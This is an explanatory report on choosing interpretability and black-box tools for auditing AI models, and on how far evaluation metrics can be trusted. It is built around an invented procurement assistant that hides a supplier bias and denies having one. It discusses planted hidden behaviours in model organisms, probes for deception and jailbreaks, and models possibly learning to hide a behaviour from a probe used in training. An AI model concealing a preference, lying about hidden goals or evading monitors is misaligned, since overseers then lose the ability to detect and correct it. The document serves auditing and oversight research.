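# Choosing interpretability tools for high-stakes AI audits when evaluation metrics disagree

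## Audits, interpretability tools and the scores used to compare them

An AI audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, usually before the developer deploys it. The model being investigated is the target model, and the person or AI agent investigating it is the investigator. Black-box tools use only the text that the investigator sends to the target model and the text it returns. White-box tools, also called interpretability tools, read or change the numbers that the model computes while producing its answer.

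An investigator doesn't have time to use every tool in depth, and published comparisons disagree about which tools work best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two small open models from Google. Ordinary prompting was better at steering a model to write about a chosen concept than every method that edits the model's internals. Methods that read the internals were best at detecting whether a text contains the concept, including a very simple one that subtracts one average from another. Sparse autoencoders, which have received a great deal of research effort, were not competitive at either task. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that they can outperform simple baselines at steering. Rankings of sparse autoencoders against each other also vary with the score used. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a design called Matryoshka did slightly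 worse than its rivals on the older scores but much better on tests of whether it keeps separate concepts apart.

### Seven tools on one invented case

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant that helps companies buy parts. Because of a flaw in the training data, the assistant recommends a supplier called Oakmere more often than price and quality justify, and it denies having any preference when a user asks. The investigator does not know about the flaw, the preference or the denials.

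Plain prompting takes the least effort, so it is a natural place to start. The investigator writes purchasing requests and looks for anything odd in the replies. A more careful test changes one detail at a time, for example by resubmitting the same three quotes with the supplier names shuffled. If the model keeps recommending Oakmere whatever its price, the investigator has observed the bias directly, without needing labels or access to the model's internals. In prefilling, a less ordinary form of prompting, the investigator writes the opening words of the assistant's reply, such as "The supplier I always favour is", and lets the model continue. Prompting can miss behaviour that the test cases don't trigger. If the bias appears only on orders above $50,000 and every test order was smaller, the replies look fine, so the investigator has to judge how much a few hundred prompts could have missed.

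White-box tools start from activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one list of numbers per token. Most of the tools here read the residual stream, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) defines as the running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far. The largest GPT-2 model, small by current standards, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token after each layer, so a 500-token purchasing request produces 38.4 million numbers, and whatever tips the recommendation towards Oakmere is presumably among them.

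A linear probe tests for one property that the investigator has already thought of. An activation x goes in and a probability comes out:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression with an activation as its input. For a toy activation (0.5, −1, 2), weights (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6, the sum is 1 and the probability is 0.73. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the same formula to flag harmful runs by AI agents. The weights come from labelled examples, though not necessarily many. Wu and colleagues trained on 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

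For the purchasing assistant, the hard part is labelling the training examples. Nobody can label examples of "secretly favours Oakmere" before suspecting it, so the investigator would have to train the probe on something broader, such as whether the quotes support a recommendation. A high reading would still need interpreting, because the probe's weights may track something that merely coincided with the label in the training examples, such as brand names or a salesman's tone. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in earlier probes that predicted whether a statement was true but failed on simple negations.

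A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor a prior suspicion. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, each of them a fixed direction among the activations. In the standard form, an encoder computes the feature strengths, h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation, x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

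L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a penalty that the developer sets. Suppose the same activation can be encoded in two ways. Three features with a total strength of 6 leave an error of 1.0, while forty features with a total strength of 20 leave an error of 0.2. At λ = 0.1 the loss is 1.6 for the three-feature code and 2.2 for the forty-feature code, so training favours the first. At λ = 0.01 the losses are 1.06 and 0.4, so training favours the second. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that the loss needs both terms because with no penalty the network can reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features, and too heavy a penalty throws information away.

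At the token just before the assistant names a supplier, the SAE's output might be "procurement documents" at 4.1, "hardware brands" at 2.7 and "allegiance" at 0.9. The SAE supplies only the numbers; a person or another language model names the features afterwards by reading passages that activate them, and can get the names wrong. The lists are also long. In *AuditBench*, a suite of test models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, and had a language model discard the tokens whose features shared no theme before their investigator saw any of the output. The investigator still has to work out whether "allegiance" has anything to do with Oakmere, and whether the SAE learned a feature for that supplier at all.

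The logit lens needs no training. A model's last step converts its final activation into a probability for every possible next token, and the lens applies the same conversion to an activation from a middle layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) found that the middle layers of GPT-2 often yielded a sensible guess at the next token, which later layers refined. So when the investigator asks which supplier to shortlist, the assistant may reply that it depends on the budget while the lens, applied two thirds of the way through the model, ranks "Oak" first. That would be a useful lead, but because the lens returns single tokens, "Oak" could also be the start of another name or refer to the wood. A rule such as "prefer Oakmere when the order is large" has no single token that the lens could return. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens reveals only some of what is in the activations.

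An activation oracle is a language model, commonly a fine-tuned copy of the target model, that takes in activations and an investigator's question in English and writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. Only the oracle's developer needs such labelled data, so an investigator can use the oracle without collecting any.

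Suppose the investigator asks whether the assistant prefers any supplier and the oracle answers "Oakmere". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can give such an answer without any insight into the assistant, by reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and answering from that text. If the request quoted Oakmere's prices, the oracle could have recovered the name this way. The answer may also be a bad guess. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express doubt, made many bad guesses. A "no" is hard to use too, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle is unable to put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) builds on this distinction between what an activation contains and what the oracle can express. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also cites a finding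 that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. One model turns an activation into a passage of English and another rebuilds the activation from that passage, so developers can train the pair without labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the NLA's use of ordinary English with an SAE's learned dictionary, whose entries somebody must name later. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method while auditing Anthropic's Claude models, as they report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe its use in pre-deployment audits as common.

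For the purchasing assistant, an NLA might produce "procurement advice, leaning towards a favoured vendor, likely the German firm Oakmere". NLAs do invent details, so Oakmere might actually be Dutch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme of a description usually fits the text even when the specifics are false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Reading the descriptions takes a while because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, a 2,000-token transcript produces 600,000 tokens of description.

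Steering changes a model's activations from x to x + αw, where w is a direction and α is its strength, and the investigator observes how the output changes. A common choice for w is the difference-in-means, which is the average activation over examples that have some property minus the average over examples that lack it. This simple method did well at detection in AxBench, but it needs contrasting examples, which are a light form of labelling. In AuditBench the investigator gets two replies to each message, one normal and one steered, for instance towards honesty. If the steered assistant writes that it usually pushes Oakmere, that is worth following up, but the same steering might produce a similar confession from a fair assistant. Trying it on a comparable model without the flaw would help to distinguish a real confession from one caused by the steering. As α increases, the text eventually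 becomes incoherent.

### Proxy metrics and rank correlation

Testing a tool by running whole audits takes a lot of resources, so developers mostly use proxy metrics, which are scores that are easier to compute and stand in for success in an audit. The main ones are listed below.

| Proxy metric | What it measures | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Average squared distance between an activation and its rebuilt version | SAEs, NLAs |
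| Fraction of variance explained (FVE) | Reconstruction error rescaled: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation | SAEs, NLAs |
| Sparsity (L0) | Average number of active features per token; a shorter list is easier to read | SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a linear probe that uses only the few features most relevant to a known concept, often just one | SAEs |
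| Automated interpretation | How often a language model, working from a written description of a feature, correctly predicts which passages activate it | SAEs |
| Disentanglement | Whether an edit changes one attribute and spares related ones: the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French | SAEs |
| Steering success | A language model's ratings of the steered text for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, combined into one score | Steering, SAE features, prompting |

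FVE is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so an average squared error of 0.3 against a variance of 1.0 gives 0.7. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8. For steering success, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each of the three qualities 0, 1 or 2 and took the harmonic mean, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so fluent text that ignores the concept gets no credit.

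A tool can do well on such scores even if an investigator learns little or something false from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA whose training began from implausible claims ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving during training while results on some audit-like tests got worse. Losing information about a rare topic also barely changes FVE. If one token in 100,000 involves Oakmere, and an SAE with an FVE of 0.7 lost everything about those tokens, its FVE would drop by about 0.000007.

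The table is also limited because no row covers all seven kinds of tool. A logit lens has no reconstruction error of the kind that SAE developers report, and an oracle has no sparsity. An investigator therefore cannot choose between an SAE and an oracle by comparing two of these numbers.

When two scores cover the same items, a rank correlation measures how far they agree on the order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. For example, reconstruction error might rank four SAEs A, B, C, D from best to worst, while a disentanglement test ranks them B, A, D, C. The two scores agree on four of the six pairs (A and B each beat C and D) and disagree about A against B and C against D. Kendall's coefficient subtracts the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the total, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use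 it to compare SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* Spearman's coefficient is based on the differences between each item's two ranks and is 0.6 for the same lists, so values of the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found an average Spearman correlation of 0.08 between metrics on a set of closely similar SAEs, which is almost no agreement.

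### Audit success on planted and unplanted flaws

Investigators ultimately want to know how a tool affects audit success, meaning how often they reach the correct conclusion about the target model. Measuring this requires target models with known flaws, so researchers deliberately train models to show a specific failure so that they can study it and test remedies. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) calls such a model a "model organism". One of the paper's model organisms gives hints about a secret word but never states it.

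In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour planted in a model without being told what it is. Anthropic describes one in which a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 puts chocolate into every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. The investigator wins by naming the one motive behind these habits. An Oakmere game would be fairly easy to set up. A team could train an assistant to favour the supplier and deny doing so, then give it to colleagues who know nothing about the training.

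Sheshadri and colleagues did this at scale, with 56 model organisms and 14 planted behaviours. Their investigator is an AI agent that works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. A language model counts the run as a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, because a run can succeed even when nine of its guesses are false, and a developer might not consider such an audit successful.

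The agent in AuditBench can always chat with the target model, so comparing runs with and without an added tool measures the tool's uplift, which is the change in audit success when the tool is added to a stated baseline. If chat alone succeeds in 6 of 16 runs and chat with an SAE succeeds in 9, the SAE's uplift is 3 in 16, or about 19 percentage points. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, because a tool that exposes Oakmere every time has zero uplift over prompts that also expose it every time. Sheshadri and colleagues found tools that surfaced good evidence in isolation but failed to improve the agent's results.

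Games on this scale are slow and costly. Running 13 tool configurations 16 times on each of 56 target models requires 11,648 investigations. A full set of runs for every design decision was impractical, so the team developed its tools against lightweight proxies.

The harder problem is that nobody planted the Oakmere flaw in the purchasing assistant, as researchers would in a model organism, so there is no answer key for checking the investigator's report. What matters is how likely a given set of tools is to expose an unknown flaw in this particular model. No one can measure this before the audit, because that would require already knowing the flaws the audit is meant to find. If the investigator finds the Oakmere flaw, shuffled quotes can confirm it, but other flaws may remain. If the investigator finds nothing, either the assistant is fair or the tools missed something.

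Auditors have no known correct answers about a model's internals either. Chanin points out that the true features of a language model are unknown, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its underlying beliefs are unobservable. The choice of tools therefore has to rest on proxy metrics and on audit success with model organisms. Proxy metrics may not predict that success, and the success may not carry over to a model that nobody tampered with. Karvonen and colleagues raise this second concern about their own tests of activation oracles, because their target models had been through narrow training that altered one or a few behaviours, whereas the training of a real product changes a model in many ways at once.

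## Deciding what the audit must find

The developer of the purchasing assistant could give an investigator four different jobs. If the developer already has examples of biased recommendations, it could ask the investigator to find more in last month's transcripts. If it has no particular concern, it could ask for a report of anything wrong. If it has noticed the Oakmere recommendations, it could ask what causes them. Or it could ask whether the assistant has any hidden preference, because it wants to promise customers that there is none. A tool that suits one of these jobs can be useless for another, and some disagreements about interpretability tools arise because people assume that a test of one job shows how well a tool does the others.

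### Four audit questions

| Question | In the Oakmere case | Tools that can help | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: where does a behaviour with labelled examples occur? | Which transcripts push a supplier against the evidence? | Linear probes, probes on SAE features, a language model that reads the transcripts, yes-or-no questions to an oracle | Usually a miss |
| Discovery: does the model do anything wrong that nobody has named? | Does the assistant do anything its developer would object to? | Open-ended prompting, SAEs, NLAs, oracles, the logit lens | A miss |
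| Explanation: what causes a behaviour that someone has observed? | Why does the assistant recommend Oakmere? | SAEs, NLAs and oracles to suggest causes; controlled prompts and steering to test them | A false explanation |
| Absence: can the developer claim that the model lacks a behaviour? | Can the developer promise that the assistant favours no supplier? | Several tools with known detection rates | A false all-clear |

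In detection, which errors matter most depends on what happens to the flagged transcripts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a biased recommendation, and a probe flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The investigator gets 95 real cases and 495 false alarms. Reading all 590 at five minutes each takes about 49 hours, which an audit usually has time for, but nobody will read the five cases the probe missed. If the developer uses the same probe to block replies automatically, the 495 wrongly blocked replies may well be the bigger problem.

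An investigator looking for unknown flaws can't use linear probes, because they need labels. The remaining tools produce leads, many of them wrong. Ruling out a false lead takes one check, such as a round of shuffled quotes, while a missed flaw ships with the product, so false leads are acceptable as long as the investigator has time to check them. A tool that produces 200 leads, two of them real, isn't much help to someone who only has time to check twenty.

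Finding "Oakmere" in the activations is not enough to explain the recommendation. The investigator also has to change the suspected cause and see whether the recommendation changes, and even this can mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by deleting 50 SAE features chosen to account for the probe's verdicts. The deletion flipped 32.7% of the verdicts when the probe read the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, but only 2.1% when it read the original activations. About 74% of the probe's signal lay in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the features explained very little of the probe's verdicts on the original activations. A developer who believes a false explanation retrains the model on the wrong data and probably stops looking for the real cause, so "cause unknown" is the safer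 answer when the evidence is thin.

No tool shows directly that a behaviour is absent. Low probe readings on every transcript are evidence of absence only if the probe would probably have reacted to the behaviour, so the investigator needs a measured detection rate. For a behaviour with labelled examples, the investigator can measure that rate on held-out ones. For a behaviour that nobody has named, the rate can only come from model organisms, which may not resemble a real product. Absence is easier to test when the claim is narrow. An investigator can test whether the assistant favours any of forty named suppliers on orders below $100,000, but not whether it has any hidden behaviour at all. A false all-clear is so harmful because it ends the search, whereas a false accusation normally leads to another look.

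One audit can move between these questions. After finding the Oakmere preference through open-ended work, the investigator can collect examples, label them and train a probe.

### Detection with labels: probes against sparse autoencoders

Detection has the best evidence of the four, because anyone with labelled examples can hold some back and score a tool on them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for such tests. The labels record, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether a tweet is happy. The team ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token. The ordinary methods were logistic regression (the linear probe) and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural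 network. For the SAE probe, they converted the activation into SAE features, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and ran logistic regression on those.

It was reasonable to expect the SAE probe to perform better when labels are scarce or wrong. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a few should be enough for most tasks, and a classifier with few inputs is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

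The measure throughout was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because a practitioner can try both kinds of probe, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a toolkit, which they call a "quiver of arrows", instead of just comparing one probe with the other. The practitioner trains every method, chooses the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and then measures its AUC on unseen test data. The value of SAE probes is the change in this test AUC when they are added to the toolkit.

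Having an extra method to choose from can make the result worse, because it adds another chance of picking a method that scored well on the validation data by luck. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with both probes would reasonably pick the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and would get 0.87 on the test data instead of the 0.89 they would have got with only the linear probe.

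With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The team then cut the training examples to as few as two, and separately varied the share of "yes" examples between 5% and 95%. In these tests the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared a linear probe and an SAE probe directly, and again the SAE probe gave no meaningful gain.

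The SAE probes also did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, as they normally do in an audit. On one task, a single SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French words at all. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the change of texts had lowered it. The main problem was therefore that even the relevant features did not generalise to the new texts. Similarly, an SAE feature for "favoured vendor" that works on English orders might not respond to German ones.

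The team at first read only the last token, although evidence of a behaviour may lie anywhere in a text. An Anthropic team had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's maximum over all tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reproduces the effect on 60 of the datasets, where the share on which SAE probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods still read only one token. When the paper's team added a non-SAE probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly vanished once they found a strong baseline. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose only slightly, within the noise.

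In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result for recognising when a user wants something harmful, a task that matters for safety. They trained on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. They tested on another 3,850 prompts from different collections, which included jailbreaks and types of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the training set lacked.

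Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE discards information the task needs.

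One result favours the SAE, which helped the team find a flaw in their data early on. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts simply detected question marks, and it worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team fixed the data before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and performed worse as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, but an ordinary linear probe exposed it too.

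The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs in its toolkit, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Besides the results on harmful intent, the team's post cites other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and known defects in the features themselves. By the end of the year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a team that judges its methods on measurable tasks connected to safety goals.

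Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, report the best result for SAEs. Working at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, they found that SAE probes using the maximum over tokens beat probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. However, their raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum over tokens, which makes little sense for raw activations, so some of the advantage may again come from a weak baseline. The SAE probes also transferred poorly from English to other languages. With few labels, the best method was to append a question to the passage ("Does the passage contain violence?") and train a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. Asking the model directly was also a strong baseline.

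Comparisons from 2026 mostly favour the plain probe. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman tested four models and found that probes on raw activations beat probes on SAE features in all of them. The AUC was 0.949 against 0.712 on the smallest model and 1.000 against 0.949 on the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model. On Llama-3.1-8B the SAE probe scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, which looks more like a fault in that SAE or set-up than a general weakness of SAEs. Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which rewards capturing whatever varies most, while the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts vary little. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from SAE features in detecting lies by Gemma-2-27B, except in a setting that pressured the model to cause harm, where they improved some of the probes.

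A linear probe, or one that learns which tokens matter, is the sensible default for detection, and using an SAE needs justification. Rahman proposes using the raw probe to flag a prompt and then the SAE to list concepts that help a person see why. A safety-related concept was among the ten strongest features in 98% of harmful prompts. That is encouraging, but the figure means little without the rate for harmless prompts.

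A probe with a high AUC may still not be ready for use, because AUC does not depend on where the investigator sets the threshold for a flag. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that harmful-request probes kept a similar AUC when moved to later versions of a model. But a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The investigator needs to reset the threshold and count false alarms on the audit's own transcripts.

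The labels also have to cover the right behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on an unusually varied set of falsehoods caught models lying about a hidden goal, where earlier deception probes had failed.

### What these tests leave open

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's reading of its own results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield better classifiers. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature names and remove those that shouldn't count. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has picked up on gender. With an SAE, a researcher can remove the gender features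 without data that separates gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the example weaker evidence than it first seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise much in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

Nanda replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs when linear probes work on that task and SAEs don't. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. He agreed that most of the promising uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses.

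That concession matters for an audit because a probe's win with 1,000 labelled examples is almost no evidence about which tool would have found Oakmere. It doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, which has to be tested separately in auditing games. NLAs, oracles and ordinary prompting are alternatives for discovery, and these comparisons tested none of them for that purpose.

Marks also argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, because nobody learns anything from the direction it finds. This matters to someone deciding whether to fund interpretability research, since many of the field's apparent successes would then count as successes of ordinary machine learning. An investigator can mostly ignore whether a probe counts as interpretability, except when the audit must explain why the model behaved as it did. That explanation has to come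 from another source, because a probe's reading is evidence only that a transcript resembles the labelled examples.

### Constraints that rule tools out

Several practical limits can rule out a tool regardless of its scores. Lack of access to the model's internals rules out the most, leaving an investigator with only black-box tools. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked under this limit when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR remotely query the final model and a "railfree" version and read the model's raw written reasoning, and required its own communications and legal team to approve METR's post. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version comes too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is still using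 the model internally.

Some evaluators got better terms in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

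OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols include a scope of work, a secure on-site environment and disclosure periods before publication. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months across training, evaluations and internal deployment, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

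Describing access as "employee-like" is less helpful for choosing tools than specifying what the investigator can do. The investigator should ask for permission to store activations, run new code on them and edit them while the model is running. Access to earlier versions of the model also helps, because comparing versions from before and after a stage of training can show where a behaviour came from.

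Compute per token matters most when the investigator wants to cover a lot of text. For the largest GPT-2, a linear probe multiplies 1,600 numbers per token, while the model has about 1.5 billion parameters, so the probe adds almost no compute once the model has run. Asking a model about each transcript takes more compute, and how much more depends on whether the questions come before or after the transcript. With a 2,000-token transcript and ten 40-token questions, putting each question first means the model has to process the transcript ten times, for a total of 20,400 tokens. If the questions come after the transcript, the model can process it once and reuse the result, for a total of 2,400. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end lost little accuracy. An NLA's descriptions are so long that it is realistic only for passages that a less compute-intensive method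 has already picked out.

A short schedule can rule out a tool that the investigator is otherwise free to use. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens and then on another 7.7 billion from chats. An outside team with six weeks on site is unlikely to repeat that, so in practice it can use an SAE only if the developer already has one for the target model or a closely related one. Probes are quicker to prepare, and the need for labeled examples may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear, SAE and attention probes and reports the finding in its title.

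A developer may also have used a tool while training the target model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies training that uses probes for harmfulness or dishonesty to shape the model. If the developer of the purchasing assistant had penalised it whenever a "biased advice" probe gave a high reading, a low reading from that probe in the audit would be hard to interpret. The assistant might have become fair, or it might have learned to represent the bias in a way the probe doesn't detect. As the title indicates, such training need not ruin monitoring, so a tool's use in training is a reason for caution more than for automatic exclusion. The investigator should get a list of the tools used in training and rely on a tool that isn't on it, or at least on a probe fitted to new examples after training.

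Someone other than the investigator must also be able to follow the result. A probe outputs a single number, but a reviewer can check it by counting errors on labelled transcripts. SAE features come with readable names, but the names can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who saw only the description would have been misled, so the report also needs the passages that activate the feature. NLA descriptions are the easiest to read, which makes their invented details easy to believe.

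Confidentiality can prevent reviewers from seeing the evidence at all. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If two tools are equally good, an investigator who expects similar terms might prefer the one whose output the developer is more likely to let others see.

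## Testing whether a difference between two scores is real

Suppose the developer of the purchasing assistant has two SAEs for it, A and B. A scores higher on one benchmark metric, B scores higher on another, and the investigator has time to use only one of them. Before deciding which metric matters more, the investigator should check whether both gaps are real. If A's own score can vary that much when it is scored twice, the metrics may not disagree.

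Chanin, one of the developers of SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in May 2026. He looked for five properties:

- Where researchers know the true quality of an SAE, better SAEs score higher.
- The score rises as training goes on.
- The same SAE gets nearly the same score under a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.
- Gaps between different SAEs are much larger than the score's own jitter.
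- The ranking does not depend on settings that shouldn't matter.

The six metrics include automated interpretation, RAVEL (the disentanglement test that tries to make a model place Paris in Japan), and two versions of sparse probing. SAEBench's original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while sae-probes uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. In both, k is the number of SAE features that the probe may use.

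Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, so it can recognise doctors by gender. The evaluator switches off the N features most associated with gender and measures how much this narrows the gap to an unbiased classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. The evaluator switches off the N features that matter most to one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others. "Top-10" means that N is 10.

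### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin ran every evaluation five times, with different seeds, on one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection for its Gemma 2 models. The seed determines, for example, which 1,000 features a language model has to describe in automated interpretation. Since the SAE stayed the same, any spread in its scores is noise. SAEBench fixes the seed to make its results reproducible, but this only hides the noise.

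| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k=5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k=5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, k=1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause (did the edit work?) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
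| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is for an evaluator who scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If the SAEs are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the difference will be within 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ, of zero 95% of the time.

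But nobody knows σ exactly. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, and with so few runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which is 2.776. The smallest reliable difference is then

|Δ|* = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

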